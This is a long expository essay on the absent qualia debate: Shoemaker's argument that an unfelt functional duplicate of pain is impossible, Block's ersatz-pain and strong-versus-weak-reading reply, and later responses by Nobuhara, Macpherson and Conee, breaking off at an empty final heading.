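# Ned Block's "Are Absent Qualia Impossible?" and his exchange with Sydney Shoemaker

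## Functionalism and Shoemaker's argument that absent qualia are impossible

The absent qualia debate in the philosophy of mind is about whether a mental state could do everything that pain does and yet not feel like anything. Philosophers use *qualia*, or *qualitative character*, to mean how a mental state feels to the person who has it, such as the hurt of a headache or the way a ripe tomato looks. Sydney Shoemaker argued in *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975) that such an unfelt state is logically impossible. In *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?* (1980), Ned Block set out to show that Shoemaker's argument fails, which requires less than showing that such a state is possible. Shoemaker replied in *Absent Qualia are Impossible* (1981).

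In the dispute, Shoemaker was defending functionalism, the view that a mental state such as pain is the state of having a certain causal role in relation to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Block thought this view was false.

### Pain as a causal role

For a functionalist, inputs are what reaches the senses and outputs are behaviour. In Block's rough sketch, tissue damage tends to cause pain, and pain tends to make whoever has it want to be rid of it and shield the damaged part of the body from whatever seems to be doing the damage. A finished theory would list many more causes and effects. Functionalists claim that the complete list would include everything that makes a state pain.

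Functionalism took shape in the 1960s, largely in the work of Hilary Putnam, with behaviourism and the identity theory as its rivals. Behaviourists had tried to define each mental state by the behaviour that goes with it. But what people in pain do also depends on what they believe and want, and someone with enough motive can hide even terrible pain. Identity theorists held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, which seems to imply that a creature with a very different sort of brain can't feel pain. Functionalists define a mental state by its relations to behaviour and to other mental states, whatever that state is made of. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), a silicon-based Martian or an android could be in pain if one of its states did what pain does.

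Block explains the idea with a vending machine. It sells Coke at ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). It has two internal states, S1 and S2, and four conditionals describe everything it does:

- If it is in S1 and gets a nickel, it puts out nothing and goes into S2.
- If it is in S1 and gets a dime, it puts out a Coke and stays in S1.
- If it is in S2 and gets a nickel, it puts out a Coke and goes into S1.
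- If it is in S2 and gets a dime, it puts out a Coke and a nickel and goes into S1.

In S1 the machine needs ten cents to dispense a Coke; in S2 it already has a nickel and needs five cents more. A dime buys a Coke in either state, but in S2 the machine also returns a nickel in change, and only in S2 does a nickel buy a Coke. Block offers "dime-desire" and "nickel-desire" as crude labels for S1 and S2, but adds that no functionalist should think a Coke machine desires anything. The serious claim concerns a far more complicated table that describes a person.

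The four conditionals do not mention levers, springs or circuits, and yet they settle what S1 is. One can turn them into a definition:

*x* is in S1 if and only if there are states P and Q such that (a nickel in P yields nothing and leads to Q) and (a dime in P yields a Coke and leads back to P) and (a nickel in Q yields a Coke and leads to P) and (a dime in Q yields a Coke and a nickel and leads to P), and *x* is in P.

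The definition of S2 is the same except that it ends "and *x* is in Q". The names "S1" and "S2" do not appear in the defining part, which mentions only coins, Cokes and unspecified states. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, gives a definition of this form for a similar machine, which indicates whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s, and concludes that the nature of such a state is "entirely relational". Although S1 and S2 are each defined in terms of the other, the definitions are not circular, because the formula introduces both states together.

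This leaves open what the machine has inside. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, remarks that S1 and S2 "can have any natures at all" provided they connect with each other and with the coins and Cokes in the right way. The machine's parts could even be spread all over the world and communicate by radio. Philosophers call the physical state that plays a functional state's role in a given machine the *realizer* of that functional state. A realizer has to make all the conditionals true, including those about coins that nobody inserts. A box that takes a nickel in S2 and drops a Coke is a machine of this kind only if a dime at that moment would have produced a Coke and change.

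A functionalist account of the mind replaces the Coke machine's four conditionals with a psychological theory. In Block's toy theory, pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes brow wrinkling. Replacing the words "pain" and "worry" with variables defines being in pain as being in a state that is caused by pin pricks and that causes both loud noises and some further state, which causes brow wrinkling. Nobody believes this account of pain, but a functionalist expects the true account to have the same form.

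Two states are *functionally identical* when they have the same causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states. Block adds that functional identity is relative to a psychological theory. In an earlier paper, *What Psychological States are Not* (1972), Block and the philosopher Jerry Fodor imagined two people who stub their toes, one most likely to say "damn" and the other "darn". Their pains differ functionally on a theory that treats the choice of word as a difference in output, but they are functionally identical on a coarser theory that lists only a tendency to swear mildly.

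### Why an unfelt pain would be fatal

Suppose a creature could be in a state that has pain's entire functional role and yet feel nothing. Functionalists define being in pain as being in a state with that role, so by their definition the creature is in pain. But if a state must feel like something to be a pain, the creature is not in pain, and the functionalist definition is wrong.

A functionalist cannot answer this by saying that no such creature has ever existed. If being in pain is the same thing as having a state with a certain role, no possible situation, however remote, contains one without the other. Shoemaker makes this point in a note, taking it from Saul Kripke's work on identity, and he accepts in his 1981 reply that if absent qualia are possible, functionalism "fails as a general philosophy of mind". A functionalist who agrees that pains must be felt therefore has to hold that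 absent qualia are impossible.

Block and Fodor had raised the difficulty almost in passing. Their main target was a specific version of functionalism that identifies each psychological state with a single state in the machine table that best describes the creature. Most of their objections applied only to that version. They pointed out, for instance, that an automaton is in one table state at a time, while a person can feel one thing while thinking another. But the objection from qualia applied to any theory that defines mental states by their causal relations.

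They began with inverted qualia, the supposed case in which two functionally identical states feel different, as when red things look to you the way green things look to me. They called this only a "prima-facie" objection and offered functionalists two defences. The first is that the laws of nature may ensure that functionally identical states always feel alike. Shoemaker thinks this defence is too weak, because if an actual inversion would refute functionalism, the mere possibility of one already refutes it. The second is that psychologists should perhaps ignore differences in feel that make no functional difference. If everyone's pains turned out to feel a little different, it might be reasonable to conclude that they were all still pains.

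The second defence makes it harder to insist that a pain must have any feel at all, since it treats the particular feel of a state as irrelevant to whether the state is a pain. Block and Fodor wrote that, for all anyone knew, the laws of nature might allow two functionally identical states of which only one has qualitative content. A functionalist would then have to count a creature as being in pain even though it felt nothing, which they found totally unacceptable.

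Block and Fodor claimed only that nobody could yet rule out absent qualia, not that absent qualia are possible, and they put the matter aside for the rest of the paper. Shoemaker admitted that a full-length reply was probably out of proportion to the couple of pages they had given the objection, but he thought philosophers raised it more often in conversation than in print. He set out to prove a much stronger claim than theirs, that absent qualia are impossible.

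### The argument from qualitative beliefs

Shoemaker first considers a quick argument that absent qualia are impossible. A person is in a given *qualitative state* whenever he or she has an experience with exactly a certain feel, such as that of Shoemaker's latest headache. Suppose qualitative states are among the "other mental states" to which pain's role relates it. Then anything functionally identical to a pain must stand in the same relation to the same qualitative state, and so must feel the same. Shoemaker does not find this very convincing. Having a certain feel is not a causal relation, so it does not belong in a causal role. A critic will also object that if inverted qualia are possible, qualitative states have no functional definition themselves and so should not be used in functional definitions.

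Shoemaker's own argument relies on the beliefs that pains produce. In the right circumstances, pains make people aware of them as feeling a certain way. This means, in part, that they produce what Shoemaker calls a *qualitative belief*, the belief that one feels a certain way. Pain thus has at least three kinds of effect: it influences behaviour, it tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with one's body, and it tends to produce the belief that one has a pain with a certain (unwelcome) qualitative character. A state functionally identical to pain has all three tendencies. So if absent qualia are possible, someone could wince, worry about the injury, and sincerely believe that it hurts, even though nothing hurts.

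Shoemaker derives two problems from this case, one about evidence and one about causes. He presents them together, but they require different assumptions.

The problem about evidence begins with how anyone would detect a case of absent qualia. Behaviour cannot reveal it, since the person behaves just like someone in pain. People usually suppose that behaviour is inconclusive because the person has better evidence from introspection. But introspection links mental states to beliefs about them, and here it yields the belief that one is in pain. All the behavioural and introspective evidence therefore indicates that the person is in pain. What, then, entitles each of us to dismiss the suggestion that our own life is like this, or that nobody has ever felt anything?

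Shoemaker imagines a "cerebroscope" revealing that someone suspected of lacking genuine pain is not in the neural state that we are always in when we are (so we think) in pain. Treating this as evidence that the suspect lacks pain assumes that *we* have genuine pain, and our grounds for this are again behaviour and introspection. Those grounds, if good enough for us, are good enough for the suspect too. Shoemaker also maintains that evidence of functional equivalence is itself evidence that the physical difference does not affect whether the suspect is in pain, though it may affect how the pain is realized. This last step is less secure than the rest, because somebody who thinks that feeling depends on a particular kind of nervous tissue will hold that the physical difference does affect whether the suspect is in pain, and will not accept functional equivalence as evidence against this.

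Fiona Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, states this reasoning as a short valid argument. If there could be states with the functional role of felt states but no feel, we do not know whether we have felt states. We do know that we have them, so such states are impossible. Macpherson rejects the conclusion but finds it far from obvious which premise to give up, and compares the argument to the old worry that one might be hallucinating everything one seems to see.

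The comparison also helps to separate the two kinds of trouble. Someone looking at a tree may be unable to exclude a perfect hallucination of a tree, but if the tree is there it is still causing the belief that it is there. Lack of decisive evidence does not make the tree causally idle. Shoemaker's second charge is that absent qualia *would* make qualitative character causally idle, and this would be worse, because an idle feature is cut off from belief altogether. Laid out in steps, it goes as follows:

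1. Suppose that a state without qualitative character could be functionally identical to a pain.
2. Then whether a pain has qualitative character makes no difference to what the pain tends to cause (Block calls this conditional the AQ premise).
3. Nobody can know about a feature of a mental state that makes no difference to what the state tends to cause (the CTK premise, after the causal theory of knowledge).
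4. People do know, at least by introspection, that their pains have qualitative character.
5. So the supposition in the first step is false.

Shoemaker supports the second step by asking what it would take to infer that a state has qualitative character as the best explanation of some physical effect. States with qualitative character would have to tend to produce effects that states without it do not. Those effects would then be part of a functional description of having qualitative character, so a state without it could not be functionally identical to a state with it. On this reasoning, anyone who believes in absent qualia must deny that there are any such effects, including effects on introspective belief.

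A similar argument about language parallels the third step. On a causal theory of reference, a word refers to a thing because of some causal connection between the thing and the use of the word. We therefore couldn't name a feature that had no effects, just as we couldn't know about it. Yet people talk all the time about how they feel and how things look, smell and sound to them, and Shoemaker finds it absurd that they should be talking about something nobody could in principle know about.

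An opponent could accept the absurdity and hold that qualitative character is beyond all knowledge. Shoemaker replies that the objection to functionalism needs the premise that pains must have qualitative character. Without that premise, a state that functions like pain but lacks qualitative character might still be a pain, and so would not be a counterexample. But if qualitative character were irrelevant to everything we know about minds, including our own, we would have no reason to think pain requires it, and denying the requirement would be "just good sense". So if qualitative character is knowable, absent qualia are impossible, and if it is unknowable, their possibility does functionalism no harm.

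### Is this verificationism?

Shoemaker's argument appeals to what nobody could detect, but he denies that it relies on verificationism, the doctrine that a statement has no factual meaning unless some observation could bear on its truth. Verificationists had long used this doctrine to dismiss the inverted spectrum as nonsense, and Block and Fodor had found their arguments unpersuasive. Shoemaker's argument requires no general link between meaning and verification, only two narrower assumptions. The first is that if there is to be any reason to think qualitative character essential to pain, "qualitative character" must refer to something knowable in at least some of the ways pains are knowable. The second is that a feature entirely independent of a state's causal powers would be unknowable, and Shoemaker is content to have this called a causal theory of knowledge.

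The defence seems fair, because one can hold that a feature with no causal effects is unknowable without holding that talk of it is meaningless. Shoemaker's remark about reference comes close to the verificationist's conclusion, since it implies that a word for such a feature would fail to name it. But he bases this on a theory of how names work rather than on a test for meaning. He also accepts that inverted qualia are possible, which verificationists usually would not.

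### Can a functionalist use qualitative beliefs?

The argument depends on counting qualitative beliefs among the effects that make up pain's role, and Shoemaker recognizes that a critic may reject this. A functional definition is supposed to contain no unexplained mental terms. The most important feature of the belief that one feels a certain way seems to be its connection with the feeling that normally causes it. If inverted qualia are possible, particular feelings have no functional definition, and so, it seems, neither do beliefs about them. Two people whose pains felt different, with no difference in any possible behaviour, would presumably also have different beliefs about how pain feels, and that difference would not show in any possible behaviour either. If the critic is right, qualitative beliefs cannot be part of the definition of pain, and a state could be functionally identical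 to pain without producing any such beliefs.

Shoemaker first responds by appealing to what people say. When a man says that he feels a sharp pain, this is good evidence that he has some qualitative state, because such states normally cause remarks like that. Denying this would mean accepting an intolerable scepticism about other people's pains. And if a state's qualitative character normally helps to cause the remark, a state without it would presumably affect behaviour differently. Shoemaker says only that this "strongly suggests" a functional difference, and the argument does not yet answer the complaint about definition.

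Shoemaker gives a fuller answer several pages later, where he distinguishes two sorts of qualitative belief. Some are about a specific feel. Suppose I name the exact way blue things look to me now, and mean the name to refer to that look whatever role it might come to play. My belief that I am having *that* experience is about one particular qualitative state, and Shoemaker concedes that it has no functional definition. But I can also believe that I am in some qualitative state or other, without singling one out. Shoemaker sees no special obstacle to defining this second sort of belief functionally, if beliefs in general have functional definitions.

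The less specific belief, that one's state has some qualitative character, is enough because the question about absent qualia is whether a state has any feel, not which feel it has. Pains cause people to believe that they are in pain. If pain is necessarily a felt state, as the absent qualia objection assumes, then people who believe that they are in pain, or at least the reflective ones, presumably also believe that their state has some qualitative character. Pain's functional role can include the tendency to cause this belief without mentioning a particular feel, and any functional duplicate of a person in pain will share that tendency.

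The argument applies most directly to creatures that can think about their own experience, since a dog or a baby in pain may have no beliefs about qualitative character. A functionalist can soften this limit by making pain's tendency to cause beliefs conditional. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Shoemaker's later view, pain tends to cause the belief that one is in pain in creatures that have the necessary concepts and are considering the question.

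Defining pain partly by the belief it causes, and the belief partly by the pain that causes it, is in itself no more circular than defining S1 and S2, which also come as a pair. George Bealer later pressed a harder version of the circularity objection. He argued that on such an account the belief either has a circular definition or is about the realizer, the underlying physical state, instead of about pain. Shoemaker and others have proposed solutions, but they did not persuade Bealer.

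## Block's reply: ersatz pain and an ambiguity about causal powers

Block accepts most of Shoemaker's argument. He does not object to a reasonable causal theory of knowledge, and he agrees that people know how their pains feel. He rejects only the AQ premise, the claim that if absent qualia are possible, then whether a pain has qualitative character makes no difference to what it causes.

Block uses *ersatz pain*, a phrase from an unpublished paper by Larry Davis, to mean a state that is functionally identical to pain but has no qualitative character. He objects that ersatz pain and genuine pain might produce the same effects in different ways. Perhaps genuine pain makes people wince and complain because of how it feels, while ersatz pain causes the same behavior by some other means. Ersatz pain would then be possible even though the feel of genuine pain mattered a great deal to what it caused.

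### The little man in the head

To make this plausible, Block describes a way to build a functional duplicate of a person. The duplicate's body looks just like yours from the outside but has a hollow cavity in its head. Neurons from the sense organs connect to a bank of lights in the cavity, and buttons on a console activate the neurons that control movement. A very large machine table, like the Coke machine's but describing you, hangs on one wall. A little man lives in the cavity, which also has a blackboard in a corner.

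Suppose you are in state 1,975 of the table. The little man writes "1,975" on the blackboard and looks at the lights, which show a pattern he recognizes as a certain input. He finds the row for that input, row 342, and follows it to column 1,975. The box there gives the next state, 7,651, and the output to produce. He erases the old number, writes "7,651", presses the buttons for that output and looks at the lights again.

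Through his efforts the body behaves just as you would, given any possible sequence of inputs. It is also functionally the same as you, at least on the simple version of functionalism that Block adopts for the example, which identifies each mental state with a state in the machine table. (Block and Fodor had attacked that version themselves, but it makes the duplicate easy to describe.)

Suppose you have a bad headache and are calling for aspirin. The duplicate is in the same functional state and makes similar sounds. The little man pressing the buttons need not have a headache, and Block asks why anyone should suppose that the whole system has one.

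He asks the same about thought. An interrogator talks to you and to the duplicate over two-way television, and you both answer in exactly the same way. You understand the questions, but the little man need not know any English, or even that the lights and buttons have anything to do with a conversation. Block notes that John Searle was using a similar example in a then unpublished paper.

Block says he does not mean this example as an argument that absent qualia are possible. He thinks intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate, and that even unshakeable ones would have to be examined critically before an argument could rest on them. He also denies that he is using the example to show that functionalism has special trouble with qualia. The duplicate seems to lack thoughts just as much as feelings, so anyone who used it against functionalism could equally well raise an objection about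 absent thoughts.

Block had tried to find a difference between thoughts and feelings earlier, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), and he summarizes that attempt in a note. Suppose the little man's table comes from an empirical psychological theory that is true of people, not just from common sense. If psychology is the science of thought, then the fact that the theory is true of the duplicate is some reason to believe that the duplicate thinks. But the science relevant to qualia may be physiology. If so, we have no corresponding reason to believe that the duplicate feels anything, because its physiology is nothing like ours. Block's reply to Shoemaker does not depend on this argument.

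Suppose that the duplicate's headache is ersatz. The duplicate calls for aspirin because a man follows the instructions for a number on a blackboard. We can't infer from this what makes you call for aspirin, which may well be that your head hurts. Yet the AQ premise would let us conclude from the duplicate's lack of feeling that your feeling makes no difference to what your headache causes. Block says that the possibility of such a duplicate neither entails this nor gives any reason to believe it.

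### Fluid, springs and coloured wires

The same inference looks plainly bad when applied to ordinary machines. A hydraulic computer performs its logical operations by moving fluid around. An electrical machine could be functionally identical to it without containing any fluid, so an "absent fluid" hypothesis is true of the hydraulic computer. Yet the fluid clearly makes a difference to how the hydraulic computer works, since the fluid's properties give some of the computer's states their effects. Likewise, a mousetrap without a spring can be functionally identical to one with a spring, but the spring is still what makes the second trap snap shut.

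Block thinks Shoemaker has a different picture in mind, in which qualia are like the colours of the wires in a computer that nobody can open. The wires might be red, but they could have been green without affecting how the computer works. Since we can't look inside, we can never find out what colour they are, or whether they have any colour at all. Block calls such a feature "epiphenomenal", meaning that it makes no difference to what happens. If qualia were like the colour of the wires, a causal theory of knowledge would indeed imply that we can't know about them. But someone who believes in absent qualia can think of qualia as like the fluid instead.

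The comparison with fluid does not show that qualitative character has effects. Someone might believe that absent qualia are possible and also believe, on other grounds, that our feelings have no effects and that neurons cause everything we attribute to feelings. Shoemaker's objection would apply to that person, but only because they hold epiphenomenalism as an extra belief. Shoemaker needs epiphenomenalism to follow from the possibility of absent qualia alone.

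Shoemaker attacks the claim that *our* pain could lack qualitative character and still have the same effects. Block defends only the weaker claim that some possible being could have ersatz pain, but he argues that this claim, if true, would still refute functionalism. If the duplicate with the little man in its head could be in the functional state that functionalists identify with pain, and yet feel nothing, then that state could occur without pain, whether or not our own pain could stop hurting and keep the same effects. Shoemaker would not dispute this inference, since he agrees that functionalism fails if absent qualia are possible. He would deny that the duplicate could be in that state and feel nothing. Block has not tried to prove that it could, but he argues that Shoemaker's argument gives no reason to reject the possibility.

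### What "entirely independent" means

After answering what he considers the most natural interpretation of Shoemaker's argument, Block considers whether another interpretation would save it. In his four-line restatement, both main premises use Shoemaker's phrase "entirely independent of the causal powers". The AQ premise is that if absent qualia were possible, pain's feel would be independent in this way. The CTK premise is that nobody can know about a feature that is independent in this way. Since people can know how their pains feel, absent qualia are supposed to be impossible. But the argument works only if the phrase has the same meaning in both premises. Shoemaker explains the phrase in a parenthesis: the presence or absence of the feature "would make no difference to the state's tendencies to bring about other states". Block finds this ambiguous. Let S be a mental state and F one of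 its features. On what he calls the Strong Reading, S itself could lack F and would still have the same causal role. On the Weak Reading, there could be a state functionally identical to S that lacks F.

The fluid in a hydraulic computer is independent of the computer's causal role on the Weak Reading, because an electrical machine could do the same job, but not on the Strong Reading, because the hydraulic computer would stop working if drained. So a feature can satisfy the Weak Reading without satisfying the Strong. Any feature that satisfies the Strong Reading also satisfies the Weak, because if S could lack F and keep its causal role, then S without F would be a state that has that role and lacks F, which is all the Weak Reading requires.

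On the **strong reading**, Block is willing to accept the CTK premise. If a mental state would have exactly the same effects without a certain feature, it is reasonable to think that nobody could know about the feature, just as nobody could know the colour of the wires. But the AQ premise becomes the claim that if absent qualia are possible, then pain could lack qualitative character and keep the same causal role. Block calls this clearly false, because the possibility of absent qualia implies at most that ersatz pain is possible, and ersatz pain is a different state from pain.

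The absent qualia objection also rules out this claim, because the objection relies on the principle that a state has to feel like something to be a pain. Anyone who holds that principle will deny that genuine pain could lack qualitative character, whatever would happen to its effects. "Clearly false" may be slightly too strong, because on many accounts of conditionals an "if" statement is automatically true when its "if" part is impossible, and Shoemaker thinks that absent qualia are impossible. But he can't assume this in an argument meant to prove it. He needs an independent reason to accept the AQ premise, and the hydraulic computer example shows that the possibility of a substitute doesn't provide one.

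On the weak reading, the AQ premise is trivially true. It becomes the claim that if a state without qualitative character could be functionally identical to pain, then there could be a state that is functionally identical to pain and lacks qualitative character. The argument then depends entirely on the CTK premise, which becomes the much stronger claim that if a mental state has some feature that a functionally identical state could lack, then nobody can know about that feature.

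A causal theory of knowledge does not support this. It requires that the thing known help to cause the belief about it. If the hurt of your headache causes you to believe that your head hurts, your belief meets this requirement, whatever might cause the same belief in a being with a little man in its head. Block calls the CTK premise entirely question-begging when the AQ premise is trivial. Everyone in the dispute agrees that we know how our pains feel. Adding that we could not know this if ersatz pain were possible just asserts that ersatz pain is impossible.

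A defender of Shoemaker could reply that knowledge may require not only the right cause but also the ability to tell one's situation apart from others in which one would have the same belief. A being with ersatz pain would also believe that it was in pain. This is the problem about evidence from Shoemaker's 1975 paper, and Block's distinction does not solve it. But the reply relies on a stronger theory of knowledge than the causal one Shoemaker cites in stating the premise.

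Block also mentions a reading of "epiphenomenal" on which physical or physiological differences between pain and ersatz pain make trouble for the AQ premise. Suppose that a state's causal powers include all of its effects, not just those that a psychological theory lists. The CTK premise is then very hard to deny, since a feature without effects would leave no trace. But the AQ premise becomes the claim that if absent qualia are possible, the feel of pain makes no difference to any effect. That does not follow, because two states can be functionally identical and still differ in effects that the theory doesn't list. A headache in a human brain, for example, affects the surrounding tissue and might show up on a scanner, whereas a number on a blackboard does neither. For all Shoemaker has shown, the feel of a pain could be responsible for some of these effects.

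This also reveals a weakness in Shoemaker's claim that no physical effect could be evidence of qualitative character. He argued that any such effect would belong in a functional description of having qualitative character. But functional descriptions refer only to inputs, outputs and other mental states, and a change in blood flow inside the skull need not be any of these.

Functionalists could widen the description to include physiological effects. The little man's system would then no longer be a functional duplicate of you, so it would not be a case of absent qualia. But then only creatures with physiology like ours could be in pain. Block considers this option in his note on *Troubles with Functionalism* and rejects it as going much too deep into "human chauvinism". It would also give up one of the main attractions of functionalism, which was supposed to allow for pain in Martians.

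### Could pain simply be the functional state?

Block explains why a functionalist might overlook the difference between the Strong and Weak Readings. If mental states *are* functional states, the two readings don't differ. A functional state consists only of its causal relations, so two functional states with the same causal relations are the same state.

Suppose a hydraulic computer stores a 1 by filling a certain tank. "The tank's being full" names a physical state that can't exist without fluid, while "storing a 1" names a functional state that an electrical machine can also be in. So storing a 1 could occur without fluid and have the same causal role. If pain is like storing a 1 and ersatz pain is possible, then pain itself could lack qualitative character, and the AQ premise is true even on the Strong Reading.

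Block replies that Shoemaker may not assume this, because the S in his premises stands for a mental state, and whether mental states are functional states is the point in dispute. The complaint seems right, because Shoemaker claims to have shown that absent qualia are impossible and wants to convince people who don't already accept functionalism. A functionalist who only wanted to show that functionalism is consistent could make the assumption and work out what follows.

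In another note, Block distinguishes the functionalism he is attacking from a weaker view. The philosopher David Lewis defines pain as the state *with* a certain causal role, and that description might pick out a brain state, just as "the first president" picks out George Washington. The functionalism that Block is attacking identifies being a pain with the property of *having* the role. Block thinks that Lewis is committed to this stronger view as well. Only the stronger view makes the Strong and Weak Readings equivalent. If "pain" merely picks out whatever state plays the role in us, that state might play it by means of how it feels, while some other state plays the same role in the duplicate without feeling like anything.

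### Shoemaker's treatment of inverted qualia

The possibility of absent qualia also matters to Shoemaker's treatment of inverted qualia, which he is willing to accept as possible. He switches from pain to colour because it is easier to separate seeing blue from how blue looks than pain from how pain feels. In *spectrum inversion*, each shade looks to one person the way a different shade, its "inverse", looks to another. The pairing must preserve every judgment about which colours are similar and which seem pure or mixed. Shoemaker admits that human colour vision may not allow such a pairing, but he thinks one is conceivable. For example, someone who saw only black, white and greys could have the whole scale reversed.

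If two people's spectra had been inverted relative to each other since birth, it seems no one could find out. Shoemaker therefore concentrates on inversion within one person's life, which people could detect. He imagines that George reports three changes in how colours look to him. First the two ends of the spectrum swap places, then the next two segments in, and finally the two in the middle. After each of the first two changes, George can easily tell apart some shades he used to confuse, and he confuses others he used to tell apart, so there is evidence of the change besides his reports. After the last change his judgments of similarity match everyone else's again, but every colour looks to him the way its inverse used to look.

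Shoemaker concludes that one cannot functionally define a particular qualitative state. Blue things now produce in George a state that things of another colour used to produce, so the state's functional role is not essential to it.

Shoemaker thinks, however, that functionalists can define *similarity* between qualitative states. People tend to believe that two objects are alike when the experiences those objects cause are alike, and that the objects differ when the experiences differ. Shoemaker suggests that a relation between experiences is qualitative similarity because it plays this role in perception. He avoids defining it by the belief that one's *experiences* are similar, because that definition would be circular.

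On Shoemaker's account, qualitative states differ from other mental states in that similarity in feel determines whether two of them are the same state. So if similarity has a functional definition, then in a sense the whole class of qualitative states has one too, even though no individual qualitative state does. This is enough to define other mental states. Seeing something as blue requires being in whichever qualitative state blue things normally produce in the perceiver at the time, and the definition need not specify which state that is. Two people whose spectra are inverted relative to each other can therefore both see the sky as blue.

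Shoemaker acknowledges that his account of similarity fits perception best, and that extending it to pain may require treating pains as impressions of bodily injury. He also acknowledges that it covers only experiences that one person can compare. Comparing two people's experiences might depend on whether they could fuse into a single person who remembered both lives.

Block maintains that this solution fails if absent qualia are possible. The internal states of the little man's duplicate resemble and differ from one another in ways that lead it to treat tomatoes as like strawberries and unlike limes, just as your experiences lead you to do. Its states therefore stand in the relation that Shoemaker calls qualitative similarity, and by his definition they are qualitative states. If the duplicate feels nothing, the definition includes states that have no qualitative character. Shoemaker was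 prepared to give up defining the particular look of blue, but functionalists would then also be unable to define what it is for a state to feel like anything. Their definitions of pain and of seeing blue would apply to a being that had never felt or seen anything in the ordinary sense. Shoemaker can therefore accept inverted qualia only if he has some other way of ruling out absent ones.

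## Could anyone know that their pain is not ersatz?

Even if Block is right that feelings have effects in us, so that you call for aspirin because your head hurts, Shoemaker can still ask how you could know by introspection that your own headache is not ersatz. The duplicate with the little man in its head calls for aspirin too. If it has beliefs at all, it believes that its head hurts, is as sure of this as you are, and would defend it in the same words.

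### Shoemaker's reply to Block

Shoemaker began his 1981 reply by saying that the issues went far beyond whether one of his arguments succeeded. He compared Block to Thomas Nagel, who had written that no familiar reductive analysis captures the "subjective character" of experience, because all of them are logically compatible with its absence.

Yukihiro Nobuhara (信原幸弘) writes in *感覚質の欠如と逆転は可能か* ("Are Absent and Inverted Qualia Possible?") that Shoemaker accepted Block's step-by-step statement of the argument with one change. They disagreed about Block's point that genuine and ersatz pain might still differ in their physiological effects. Nobuhara adds that Block has some sympathy for identifying the feel of pain with a physiological property. If the two are identical, a being with a different physiology could have ersatz pain, while the feel of our own pain would have many effects through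 which someone could know about it.

Shoemaker argues in reply that, given the meaning of the word "pain", the feel of pain cannot be a physiological property. If he is right, Block loses his most concrete example of a feel whose effects a psychological theory leaves out. But Shoemaker's argument now also needs a premise about what feelings are. In 1975 he had relied on what people know about their feelings.

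Arguments from meaning also face the familiar difficulty that people used the word "water" well for centuries before anyone knew that water is H2O. Saul Kripke thought that pain differs from water in this respect, because whatever feels like pain is pain, while a liquid can seem to be water without being water. But Kripke's view doesn't help Shoemaker much. As Macpherson notes, Kripke would presumably have used the same reasoning to defend cases in which someone imagines pain's functional role without the feeling.

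Macpherson also reports that Shoemaker's 1981 paper distinguishes functional roles that include introspective beliefs from those that don't. Suppose we describe a state only as being caused by injury and making people wince, run away and say "I'm in pain". A state with no feel might fit this description without threatening anyone's self-knowledge, because the description doesn't guarantee that the person believes they are in pain. The threat arises only if the description also requires the state to produce that belief, which is the case Shoemaker's argument from self-knowledge addresses.

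### What a brain scan leaves out

Nobuhara thinks that Shoemaker could have answered Block without discussing the meaning of "pain". A scan might tell a doctor whether a patient's pain is genuine, but patients don't consult scans to find out whether they hurt, and they usually know nothing about the physical state that realizes their pain. Shoemaker had said from the start that people can know their feelings by introspection. Nobuhara writes this into every premise:

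1. If absent qualia are possible, genuine and ersatz pain do not differ in their effects in any way that would let someone tell them apart by introspection.
2. If a state with some feature and a state without it do not differ in that way, nobody can know about the feature by introspection.
3. People can know about qualitative character by introspection.
4. So absent qualia are impossible.

Physiological effects no longer help Block, since introspection doesn't detect them. But the second premise requires more for knowledge than a causal theory does. Someone looking at a tree may know that it is there, even if they couldn't tell it from a perfect hallucination. Perhaps we know in much the same way that our pains hurt, because the hurt causes the belief and ersatz pain is too remote a possibility to matter.

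Macpherson considers two theories of knowledge that would support this answer. According to the *safety* principle, a person knows something only if their belief would also be true in every similar situation in which they held it. According to *reliabilism*, a belief can be knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On either theory, a sufficiently remote chance of error does not prevent knowledge.

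She finds both unsatisfactory here because they imply only that people know they have feelings *if* certain outside conditions hold. That may be the best anyone can do about the external world, but she thinks we know unconditionally that we have feelings. She imagines being the only person on Earth who isn't a *zombie*, a being that functions just like a person but whose states have no qualitative character. Most uses of introspection there would lead to false beliefs, so introspection would not be reliable. Yet she thinks she could still know that she had feelings.

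A reliabilist can deny this, and Macpherson admits that she hasn't argued for the intuition. But Shoemaker would probably share her dissatisfaction. Saying that we know we have feelings provided that zombies are rare hardly answers his question about our own case.

### Would ersatz pain seem different from the inside?

Conee (1985), in *The possibility of absent qualia*, rejects the first premise instead. He thinks that people could tell the two states apart by introspection. As Nobuhara explains the proposal, someone who attends to a genuine pain comes to believe that it presents the quality of hurting, while someone who attends to an ersatz pain comes to believe that it presents the quality of being a state in which one looks for a feel and finds none. Nobuhara remarks that this is a strange quality.

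It is not obvious how functionally identical states could produce different beliefs. Conee's explanation relies on the objection Shoemaker had tried to answer in 1975, that a functionalist can't use these beliefs to define pain because they essentially involve feels. If these beliefs are not part of pain's functional role, two states can share that role and still differ in which of the beliefs they cause.

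So a person with ersatz pain has contradictory beliefs about it. On reflection they believe that their pain is genuine, because that ordinary belief *is* part of the role, but from introspection they also believe that it is ersatz. Conee accepts the contradiction and agrees that the condition is abnormal, but he doesn't think this makes it impossible. The condition is stranger than it first sounds, because a functional duplicate has to behave just as we do. Someone with ersatz pain could never tell anyone what they had discovered, or even hesitate before asking for aspirin.

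Nobuhara asks what kind of belief "my pain is ersatz" is. If it is an ordinary belief that one could put into words, there seems no reason to exclude it from pain's functional role. But then ersatz pain can't cause it, because genuine pain doesn't. If the belief consists in a feel, it is hard to see how it contradicts anything, just as an observation doesn't contradict a statement until someone states what they observed.

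He thinks that "awareness of pain" has two meanings. It can mean feeling the pain, which is just the pain itself. It can also mean the later thought that one is in pain, which doesn't itself hurt, just as remembering yesterday's toothache doesn't hurt. Conee needs a single state that is both a feeling, so that it differs between the two people, and a belief about the pain, so that it can be knowledge. Shoemaker can accept this criticism and add that he has been discussing the ordinary belief, which both people have.

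### Beliefs that contain a feeling

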